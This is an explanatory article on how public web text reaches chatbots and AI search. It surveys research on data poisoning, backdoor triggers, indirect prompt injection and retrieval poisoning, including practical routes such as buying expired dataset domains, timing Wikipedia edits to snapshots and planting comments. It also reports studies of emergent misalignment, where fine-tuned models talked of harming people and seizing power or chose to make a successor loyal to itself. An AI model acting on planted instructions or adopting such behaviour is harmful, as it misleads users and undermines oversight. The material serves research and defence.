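# Manipulation and poisoning of public-facing AI systems through online content

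## How text written by the public reaches an AI system

Chatbots and AI search tools draw on text from the open web, where almost anyone can write. Products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce language from enormous collections of text, most of it web pages. Many of these products also search the web while they answer, keep notes on their users or take in posts from social networks. A stranger whose text reaches a chatbot in one of these ways can therefore affect what it tells somebody else, by accident or on purpose. Computer scientists study deliberate manipulation as security research, though it has a lot in common with older practices such as comment spam and gaming search rankings.

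Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above search results, once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. The advice came from a joke posted eleven years earlier on Reddit, a discussion site. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) cites the episode as a sign that the risk is real. The commenter cannot have meant the joke for AI Overviews, which did not exist yet. It reached the answer through a search engine, but a comment like that can reach an AI system in at least four other ways.

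### Five routes from a comment to an answer

The slowest route is through pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, copies the thread. The developer strips out menus and code, filters out what looks like junk and adds the rest to the training text. The model then predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in that text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more likely next time. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens for this. A single comment is a tiny fraction of that text. It usually shifts the parameters slightly, without creating an entry that anyone could look up and delete.

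Most comments posted online never reach an AI system's training text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated comments on pages from a public web crawl and ran them through one openly published filtering process. They estimated that an attempt on a given page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training text. One person posting one comment is therefore very unlikely to succeed, but someone using software to post hundreds of thousands of comments could get some through.

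A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so developers use post-training to turn it into a useful assistant. They train it on a comparatively small set of good example answers, ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then use reinforcement learning to push the first model towards answers that score well. A forum comment does not enter this material automatically, because someone has to select it. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) points out that many training pipelines first select examples by quality score, whereas earlier poisoning studies mostly assumed that the planted samples were already in the training data.

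*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats everything after pretraining as beyond the reach of arbitrary web participants. That seems right for people who can only post on websites, but it is less clearly right for ratings because, as NIST notes, both example answers and preference data may come from large numbers of human participants. If a developer trains on its own users' ratings, those users can influence the model, and some may do so in bad faith.

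Online text can also enter an assistant's memory, which doesn't change the model's parameters. Some assistants save short notes about a user ("prefers formal replies") and use them in later conversations. The user is supposed to decide what is saved, but Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies, over 60 days of email traffic, to write to this memory for promotional purposes. The companies used "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. A forum comment could carry a similar instruction. If someone asked an assistant to summarise the thread and it followed the instruction, the note would remain after the conversation ended. It would affect only that user, who could delete it from the settings page but might not think to look there.

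Some chatbots operate inside a social network and take in posts soon after people publish them. In the simpler design, the chatbot uses the posts only for its current reply. In a riskier design, it keeps learning from them. Microsoft's Tay did this on Twitter in 2016, and the company took it down within 24 hours.

The pizza joke reached the system through search. The system turns a question into search queries, fetches pages or short extracts from them, and gives that text to the model along with the question. This is called retrieval, and it too leaves the model unchanged. A good part of the retrieved text is user-generated content, such as comments, forum posts and wiki edits. Zhang and colleagues studied three open-source "deep-research agents", which run many searches and write a report with citations, and found that 17 to 23% of the web addresses the agents retrieved were on user-generated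 content platforms. The test questions leaned towards topics where people ask strangers for advice, such as restaurants and cancelling a subscription, so the share for all questions may well be lower.

Retrieval can quickly bring new web text into AI answers. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published an article on his personal website ranking himself first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude did not treat it as true.

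Website operators have some control over which routes are open. OpenAI runs one crawler for training (GPTBot) and another for search (OAI-SearchBot), and a site can allow one and refuse the other in its robots.txt file, which contains instructions for crawlers. Search results take about a day to reflect a change to that file. A third program, ChatGPT-User, visits pages in response to users' questions, so robots.txt rules may not apply to it. Specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that Anthropic also runs separate training and search crawlers, and that about 13% of 668,523 websites sampled in September 2026 had AI-specific robots.txt rules. Refusing a training crawler does not remove comments from a model that has already been trained on them.

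The table sets out what the routes mean for somebody who wants to plant text, or to get rid of it.

| Route | Who can write to it | How soon a change shows | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Anyone who can post on pages that crawlers copy | When a model trained on a newer crawl comes out | Possibly as long as the model stays in use, though later training can weaken it | Retrain from scratch or from an earlier saved version; cheaper "unlearning" methods give weaker guarantees |
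| Post-training data and ratings | Contributors of example answers, paid raters, and users whose ratings the developer trains on | After the next round of training | Until further training overrides it | Remove the bad data and repeat the stage |
| Stored memory | The user, plus anyone whose link or page gets the assistant to save a note | In the next conversation | Until someone deletes the note | Delete the note |
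| Posts on a social network | Any account holder | Almost at once | While the chatbot still fetches the post; longer if the system learns from posts | Delete the post; for a system that learns, restore an earlier version or shut it down |
| Search results | Anyone who can publish, edit or comment on a page that the search finds | Once the search index has the new text; within 24 hours in Germain's test | While the page stays up and ranks well | Remove or correct the text, then wait for the index to catch up |

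Text that changes what a model has learned generally acts more slowly and is harder to remove than text that changes only the model's current input, which is easy to remove once somebody notices it. The "how long" column has the weakest support. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long a planted comment survives moderation or how search results change over time. For pretraining, *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites an experiment in which controlling 0.1% of the training text produced behaviours that persisted through post-training, but Graf and colleagues saw most of their effect fade during post-training, especially in larger models.

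### Accident, poisoning and injection

In absorption, a model learns harmful patterns from ordinary online text that nobody planted for it, such as the insults and stereotypes in old forum threads. The pizza joke wasn't planted for a model either, but it arrived through search, so the model need not have learned anything from it.

Data poisoning is the deliberate counterpart, in which someone places content in the data a system learns from in order to change its behaviour. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it in much the same way and then describes planted samples with triggers, but poisoning doesn't need a trigger. It can, for example, make a model favour one car maker over another in every conversation. A backdoor is the narrower case, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary questions about cars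 can expose the favouritism, but a tester who never happens to enter a backdoor's trigger will see a model that behaves normally.

Retrieval poisoning means planting content where a system will fetch it when answering a question, such as a fake restaurant recommendation in a popular thread, without changing the model itself. In an indirect prompt injection, the planted text contains an instruction to the assistant, which may obey it as though the user had given it. NIST explains that LLMs are vulnerable to this because they receive data and instructions through the same channel. The model gets one long text, and nothing in the format reliably marks which parts are data and which are instructions. A single comment can be used for both retrieval poisoning and prompt injection.

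This differs from coaxing a chatbot into a bad answer in a private conversation. Security researchers call that a direct prompting attack, or a jailbreak when the aim is to get around restrictions on what the model may produce. The user who coaxes the chatbot also receives the answer, so a screenshot of a chatbot ranting is poor evidence that anyone has tampered with its sources, unless it also shows the conversation that led up to the rant.

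Two cases are borderline. A "Summarize with AI" link puts a company's words into the user's own input box, so they look like a direct request to the assistant. When a system learns from its conversations, as Tay did, coaxing it in one exchange can change what it tells everyone afterwards. NIST's distinction still works for the link at least, because the attacker is a third party and the primary user is often the one harmed.

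### Three questions to ask of any claim

"Someone manipulated a chatbot through the web" is really three claims, and they need different evidence.

Text planted on the web does not necessarily reach an AI system. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier work on retrieval poisoning for generally assuming that the attacker could write to the document collection, and Graf and colleagues similarly criticize pretraining studies that never followed planted text through the filters. Graf and colleagues' own figure of 0.13% comes from one open pipeline, and the crawlers and filters at the big AI companies may behave differently. Outsiders often cannot check whether a system took in a particular page. When Zhang's group studied commercial research agents from OpenAI and Google, they could see which pages the final reports cited but not which pages the systems had fetched.

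**Did it change the output?** Answering this takes a comparison with the same system without the planted text, and some care about what the percentages count. In one of the Zhang experiments the researchers added about 13 words promoting a made-up product or business to the search extract of a single page. The chance of a mention in the finished report breaks down as

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention, given exposure),

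where exposure means that the search returned the altered extract to the agent. For an agent called Co-STORM the figures were 60.6% × 50.6%, or about 31%. Whenever the text was returned, the agent also cited the page it came from. So "cited 100% of the time", "mentioned half the time" and "mentioned in under a third of reports" are all true of the same experiment, and a headline writer can take their pick.

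The measured effect depends just as much on the stage of training at which researchers test the model. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, planted comments making up 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured brand by 19 percentage points over a clean model. After post-training on clean examples, the gap was 2.6 points. They measured preference by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to two ready-made sentences, which is quite different from testing what it would write to a customer who asked for advice.

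There is little evidence on whether the changed output affected people. Microsoft counted attempts and reported that their effectiveness varied by assistant and over time, but its example of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract on tampered advice is invented. Zhang and colleagues altered search results only inside their own test set-up, for ethical reasons, so no member of the public read the affected reports. They do describe online communities that changed their moderation after finding posts meant to sway AI answers, but this was a burden on moderators rather than on people who trusted a chatbot. Settling the question would take records of who saw an altered answer and what they did next. The companies that run the chatbots are the most likely to have records of who saw one.

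## What models learn from toxic web text when nobody is attacking

A model learns the abuse in old forum threads the same way it learns grammar and geography, by training to predict the next token.

For each token in the training text, the model receives a penalty of −log P(token | preceding text), where P is the probability it gave to that token. It gets the lowest average penalty by matching the frequencies in its data. If 30% of the replies to a certain kind of forum post open with an insult, the best possible predictor gives insults a 30% probability after such a post. After a page from a nursing manual, it would give those insults almost no probability. Models learn stereotypes and conspiracy claims the same way. If pages about engineers mostly say "he", then "he" becomes the likelier word, and a text that opens like a blog about secret vaccine plots will probably continue like one.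 The penalty doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true, so false sentences count as much as true ones.

### Two early demonstrations

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how easily language models produce toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each in half, and had five models write 25 short continuations of each opening half. They used Perspective API, an automated rating tool, to estimate how likely a reader was to find each continuation rude or disrespectful, and counted anything rated at 50% or more as toxic. The chance of at least one toxic continuation was between 82 and 90% after a toxic opening, and between 44 and 60% after a harmless one.

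Those figures are high partly because each model had 25 tries at each prompt. If all harmless prompts carried the same risk p, then 1 − (1 − p)^25 = 0.5 gives a p of about 2.7% for a single continuation. That is still a lot for a product with many users. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a later Google model, describes even 1 toxic suggestion in 100 as likely to be very problematic. The GLaM model's continuations also closely tracked the toxicity of the prompt. In the original web sentences, a toxic first half did not make a toxic second half more likely, though how the sentences were sampled partly explains this. Models may therefore follow context more closely than human writers do.

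A smaller experiment in the same study gives the best evidence that the training text causes the toxic output. Gehman and colleagues continued the pretraining of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on either toxic or non-toxic documents. For harmless prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation rose from 48% to 77% after training on the toxic documents and fell to 23% after training on the non-toxic ones. Banning a list of swearwords from the original model's output only lowered the chance to 43%.

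Two years later Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, trained a model on far more extreme text. *GPT-4chan Model* (Kilcher, 2022) describes how he fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by training it a little further on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The data came to 134.5 million posts, according to The Next Web. Kilcher then deployed the model on the same board through bots that, The Gradient reports, posed as humans. Ten bots wrote 15,000 posts in 24 hours, according to Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic*, and Kilcher claimed that this was more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. *Automated Trolling*, a University of Pittsburgh case study, quotes his verdict that the model was "good, in a terrible sense". By the time Analytics India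 Magazine published *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, more than 200 people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had signed a petition against the deployment.

GPT-4chan is a weak experiment. It had no comparison model, and its last stage of training used only text from a hateful board, so we can learn little from it about models for which 4chan is a small part of a huge collection. The online discussion *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* tentatively suggested that the model had beaten GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test designed to elicit popular misconceptions. If the result holds up, a hateful style and a tendency to repeat falsehoods may be less closely linked than one would guess.

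### What post-training leaves in place

The biggest change since then is the post-training that chatbots get today, which none of these models had. Post-training makes polite answers far more probable, but it seems to delete little of what the model learned in pretraining. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Lee and others, who found that such training bypasses the mechanism that produces toxic text but leaves it intact. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites a related finding by Qi and others that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. This helps explain why some jailbreaks work by getting the model past its opening words.

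Later training can therefore bring unwanted behaviour back, even when the new text isn't hateful. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) took four finished chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and gave them further next-token prediction training on posts from Twitter (now X). In the first comparison, the junk set held posts of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, and the control set held posts of over 100 tokens with none. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens, whereas large models are pretrained on trillions. In the second comparison, a language model sorted posts into sensational and well-written ones. After training on the posts, every model received brief instruction training.

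The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had scored 77.2% on a set of school science questions when prompted to reason step by step. It scored 72.1% after training on the control posts and 57.2% after training on the junk. Mixtures with 20, 50 and 80% junk led to scores of 71.2, 69.3 and 64.1%. In most of its wrong answers, the model had skipped the reasoning. The researchers also varied length and popularity separately, to test whether short posts had simply taught the model to write short answers. Popularity alone lowered the science score by 16.6 points and length alone lowered it by 10, so brevity can't be the whole explanation.

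The safety results are harder to interpret. On a test of compliance with harmful requests, where a higher score is worse, Llama 3 went from 61.4 to 68.0 after training on the control posts and to 88.8 after training on the junk. In the comparison based on writing quality, the "good" posts raised the score to 83.8 and the bad ones to 84.4, so nearly all of the increase came from further training on tweets of any kind. The study's most quotable result, a rise in "psychopathy" on a personality questionnaire, is even less reliable. That score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after the control posts alone, and a half-junk mixture produced a lower score than no junk.

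The damage lasted, although "brain rot" overstates it. After Xing and colleagues retrained the model on 50,000 clean instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, it still scored 17.3 points below the untouched model on the science questions. They call the work a pilot study and limit their claims to Twitter posts and the models they tested. The effect may also be much smaller for a developer who mixes tweets with better text. When the researchers sorted posts by writing quality, replacing a fifth of the junk with control posts brought the science score back to the control level.

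### Bad advice that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, usually harmful ones. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including talk of harming people and taking over the world.

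OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect and traced part of it to pretraining. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on separate sets of bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each set made the model broadly misaligned. They then looked for patterns of internal activity that had grown stronger. The most influential one responds, in ordinary pretraining text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Boosting this "toxic persona" pattern in the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned.

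This suggests how toxic web text could affect a chatbot's behavior even if the chatbot never quotes it. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes bad advice more probable, and one easy way to do that is to strengthen a villain persona learned in pretraining, which also strengthens the persona's other habits. This explanation is plausible, and the boosting experiments support it, but they don't establish which web pages GPT-4o's persona came from or how many such pages were needed.

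How common the effect is depends heavily on the model and the examples. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models trained on insecure code, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In 5 of 7 affected runs, the researchers could avoid it by stopping early and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that in two families of smaller models, insecure code has the effect only on versions specialised for programming.

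Training on bad advice misaligns models more than training on bad code does. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27 to 35% for models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, across 168 prompts outside those subjects. So a small model that shows little misalignment after training on insecure code may still become misaligned when trained on other data.

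The headline percentages should be treated with some caution, though. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original study's 20% rate came from eight questions picked for their interesting answers, while the 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) finds that the effect varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicts how it will do afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared 8 open models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

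*Position* (2026), which argues that this line of research needs stronger evidence, reports a result that the "bad data" explanation does not easily explain. After models were fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences, 5.9% (aesthetic preferences) and 4.5% (scatological preferences) of their coherent answers were classed as misaligned. Another group found about the same rate, 4.0%, after fine-tuning on insecure code. Any unusual fine-tuning may disturb a model enough to produce rates this low, but rates of 30 or 40% are much harder to explain that way.

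In some experiments, a small number of good examples seemed to repair misaligned models. Wang and colleagues brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal with 120 examples of secure code. Rao and colleagues saw a similar recovery in a 14-billion-parameter model after 40 examples of good financial advice, which also seemed to protect it against a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model became misaligned again.

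What does this mean for ordinary web text? Most of these experiments used synthetic answers, written to be wrong and concentrated in the last stage of training. In mixtures of good and bad examples, Wang and colleagues saw misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. When they fine-tuned on natural text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. A scattering of bad medical tips in a web crawl is a long way from either threshold. (Deliberate poisoning can work at far lower shares, as later sections explain.)

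### Stories about misbehaving AI

The web is also full of text about AI, from science fiction to research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. Developers tell a chatbot that it is an AI, so it might predict that it should act like the AIs it has read about. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each.

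The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and a second on the same text with most of the material about AI removed. They trained a third on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents describing AIs behaving badly in difficult situations, and a fourth on a similar mix in which the AIs behaved well. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often each model chose the misaligned one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself.

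| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column, which shows the held-back scenarios, is the fairer test. The researchers generated thousands of synthetic documents for each scenario in the middle column, so a model's results there could reflect training on nearly the same situation. On the held-back scenarios, stories about good AIs cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while stories about bad AIs made no difference.

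The main evidence that ordinary talk about AI does harm is therefore the comparison between the first two rows. The gap is large, but the filter removed AI text in general as well as stories about evil machines, and it replaced about 9% of the pretraining text with repeats of other documents. Each row also comes from a single training run, because one run takes about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. The researchers varied the wording of the questions, which measures how consistent one model's answers are but not how much a second run would differ.

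After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with added good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model pretrained with added bad examples also chose it less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, but they found lasting harm when they added the bad examples in other ways. The test also used two-option questions on a small model, whose answers may have little to do with what a capable model would do with real tools.

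### The case against removing all toxic text

Many developers delete some toxic pages before training. One objection is that the filters wrongly flag text from some groups more often than others. Gehman and colleagues note that automated detectors, including the one they used, overestimate toxicity in African American English and in text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". A filter built on such a detector would remove harmless text by the people it is meant to protect.

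*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) measured how filtering affects text about people. The study ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl, a public web archive, and counted how many sentences each filter removed that mentioned people listed in Wikidata, an online database. A widely used list of banned words removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. For people from post-colonial countries or minorities, it removed 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. Perspective API showed almost no difference between the groups, and two filters for writing quality removed a larger share of the sentences about men. The bias therefore depends on the filter, and it is hard for outsiders to assess because developers now seldom publish theirs. The counts also don't show how many of the removed sentences were abusive.

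A second objection is that a model may need some toxic text to recognise and avoid toxicity. Li and colleagues cite a study by Longpre and others in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying it and at answering questions in most subject areas. In their own experiment, Li and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus 0 to 25% from 4chan, taken from the same archive Kilcher used.

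Their explanation is geometric. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activity, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length one. A value near 1 means that pushing the model away from concept i also pushes it away from something else. In a toy model, concepts that were rare in the training data had high entanglement, which fell as the data included more of them. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has hardly seen any will have a blurred idea of it, and correcting it will damage other abilities.

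Before any correction, the model whose training data was 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean one, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a toxicity test that runs from 0 to 100. After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the 4chan model was less toxic, at 27.5 against 38.9. Directly nudging the models' internal activity away from toxicity produced a larger gap, 16.3 against 36.3 at the gentlest setting. This benefit peaked at around 10% 4chan text and then shrank. Fine-tuning on good example answers left little difference between the two models (37.6 against 39.3).

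I would not read this as a recommendation to train models on 4chan, and Li and colleagues call a 25% share exaggerated. The result concerns rude and hateful language in a small model, and without correction that model is more toxic. The finding still undermines the assumption that cleaner training text always makes a safer chatbot. Tice's results partly support this. Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more and did not require deciding which existing pages to delete.

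### Model sizes and doses

The experiments differ enormously in how much bad text they used and when the model saw it.

| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Bad text | Share and stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | 0.5 to 8 billion | About 1.2 million tokens of tweets | Up to 100% of a short extra stage |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, size undisclosed | Up to 6,000 examples | Up to 100% of fine-tuning |
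| Schreiber and Goldstein | 4 to 671 billion, plus GPT-4o | 5,400 examples of insecure code | All of fine-tuning |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | About 5.5 billion synthetic tokens | About 1%, throughout pretraining |
| Li and colleagues | 1 billion | 4chan posts, in a total of 20 to 26 billion tokens | 0 to 25% of pretraining |

Timing matters as well as quantity. In models tested before post-training, Tice and colleagues found larger changes when they added their documents near the end of pretraining than when they spread them throughout. Ordinary forum abuse is scattered through pretraining, mixed with other text, and followed by post-training. The experiments in the bottom two rows come closest to that situation, but their largest models have 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in public use.

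## How planted text gets into training data

To teach a model a particular claim, an attacker first has to get it into the training text, a step that many poisoning studies take for granted. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to do this. Both require the attacker to know in advance which sources a dataset uses. But most training text comes from the wider web, where an attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will take, and the planted text has to survive several rounds of cleaning.

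### From web page to training text

Training collections with published methods usually start from Common Crawl, a public web archive. According to Graf and colleagues, it supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open training collection, and all of the documents in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Graf and colleagues ran the cleaning steps described here on planted comments, and took most of the steps from Dolma 3.

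Common Crawl leaves out a lot of online text. Some sites refuse crawlers in robots.txt, others limit how many pages one visitor may fetch, and legal agreements put some off limits. Text planted on those sites never reaches the archive. Common Crawl also saves only the HTML that a site's server sends and doesn't run the scripts that a browser would use to fill in the rest of the page.

This is why advertisements fail as a route, even though anyone with a budget can buy space on thousands of pages whose owners never approve the wording. The saved page contains only an empty slot, which a script fills when someone opens the page in a browser. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none held a text advertisement. They then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts. Most slots were now filled, but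 three-quarters of them held a sealed frame whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but this was Google's own topic suggestions or stray code. The study did not cover sponsored articles or ads that a site's owner inserts by hand, so these may still be a way in.

After the crawl, an extraction program pulls the readable text out of the HTML and discards menus and other boilerplate. Comments often remain because most sites store them as ordinary text in the page, like the article above them.

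Simple rules then discard any page that has a blocklisted address, an unusual length, too many symbols for its number of words, or repetitive text. A large block of planted gibberish might get a page rejected, but two fluent sentences under a long article should hardly change the page's statistics. For an English collection, a language filter then keeps only pages that contain at least two very common English words and that a classifier rates as more than 65% likely to be English.

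Next, a quality filter uses a small classifier to score each page and discards pages that fall below the threshold for their topic. The score does not measure whether a page is true. In one test, a page with an added comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored almost 300 times the minimum.

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a document. In this pipeline it had no effect on planted comments, presumably because two different articles with the same comment are still different documents. Checking for repeated paragraphs might catch a comment pasted across many sites, unless the attacker varied the wording.

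Some developers use a language model to rephrase messy web pages as cleaner prose. To test whether planted text survives this step, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed every filter, using 257 to 310 pages for each kind. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rephrase the pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of the pages, questions repeated word for word in 1.0%, and claims that one company or product was better than a rival in 65.3%. The low rate for gibberish makes sense because it has no meaning, and a paraphrase is supposed to change a text's form while keeping its meaning.

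The fourth kind paired a backdoor trigger with a harmful answer. The answer survived rewriting in 70% of pages, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Rewriting would therefore disable most backdoors of this type but leave most of the harmful text in the collection, so it is a poor defence against anyone who wants to spread a false claim in plain English.

### Buying the addresses in a published list

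The first attack that Carlini and colleagues describe avoids the crawl. Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage their makers from handing out the images themselves. Each user then downloads the images separately, possibly years after the maker looked at the addresses.

When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can register it and control what later downloads from it contain. The captions don't change, because they are part of the dataset's published list. This is called split-view poisoning because the dataset's maker and its users see different content at the same address.

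At July 2023 prices, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset studied by purchasing expired domains for no more than $60 a year. For a budget of $1,000, the paper gives a range of 0.02 to 0.79% of images in its text but 0.01 to 0.61% in its table. Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. Expired domains had hosted 6.5% of the images in PubFig, a collection of celebrity photographs from 2010, but only 0.3% of those in LAION-2B-en, from 2022. New datasets can also be exposed when they are released. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

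The attack matters only if people still download the old lists. To find out, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, logged the requests, and answered each with an error instead of a picture. Counting downloads by strict rules, they recorded more than 800 that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack. The only suspicious domain belonged to a reseller showing advertisements.

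Researchers tested the effect of swapped images by replacing some in their own copy of LAION-400M and training an image model on it. When they swapped 1,000 images for each target picture, about 0.00025% of the dataset, the model mislabelled the target in 60% of cases.

None of this was tested on text. A corpus built from Common Crawl already contains the pages' text, so buying a domain afterwards doesn't change existing copies. The buyer could publish new text there and wait for the next crawl, but that text would have to pass the same filters as any other page.

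### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time has little chance of reaching a training set. But developers download periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, because it does not allow crawlers to scrape the live site. If a false edit is on a page when the snapshot program copies that page, the edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer undoes it a minute later.

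Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could predict when a Wikipedia article would be copied. At the time of their study, a program copied English Wikipedia twice a month. Each run took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An outsider could therefore use an article's place in the previous run to estimate when the next run would reach it, usually to within about 30 minutes.

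They then estimated how often an edit would last long enough. Using 18 months of edit records, they found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. An attempt fails if the edit comes after the copy, or if it comes so early that a volunteer removes it first. So the success rate is the average, over all articles, of

[1 − P(reverted before the copy)] × [1 if the edit comes before the copy, otherwise 0].

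The estimate for English Wikipedia was 6.5%, based on the less favourable end of the possible copying times for each article. Estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those languages were more exposed than English. Smaller Wikipedias are quicker to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing easier to guess. Training sets for those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

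The researchers calculated the 6.5% figure without editing any articles. Wikipedia would almost certainly block anyone who tried to alter that many. However, the estimate assumes only one attempt per article, and a persistent vandal could make several. A few well-timed edits to chosen articles seem much more plausible than mass poisoning.

Such edits would matter more in some training sets than in others. Wikipedia provided over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model, but Graf and colleagues put its share of the documents in Dolma 3 at only 0.067%.

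### The odds for a planted comment

Because Wikipedia is such a small part of a modern collection, Graf and colleagues turned to comment sections on ordinary websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release and found signs of a comment system on 3.4% of them. In their saved copies, they replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the cleaning steps. The table applies their rates to a million pages.

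| Step | Share that gets through | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment system | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The extraction program keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three rates multiply to about 5.5%, so the chance that an attempt on a given page succeeds is

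P(inclusion) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker who wants n planted documents in the collection must try to comment on about n / P(inclusion) pages. For 250 documents, which were enough to install a backdoor in experiments described in the next section, that is 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. The attacker could post comments on at most about 6,500 of those pages, because the rest would have no comment system.

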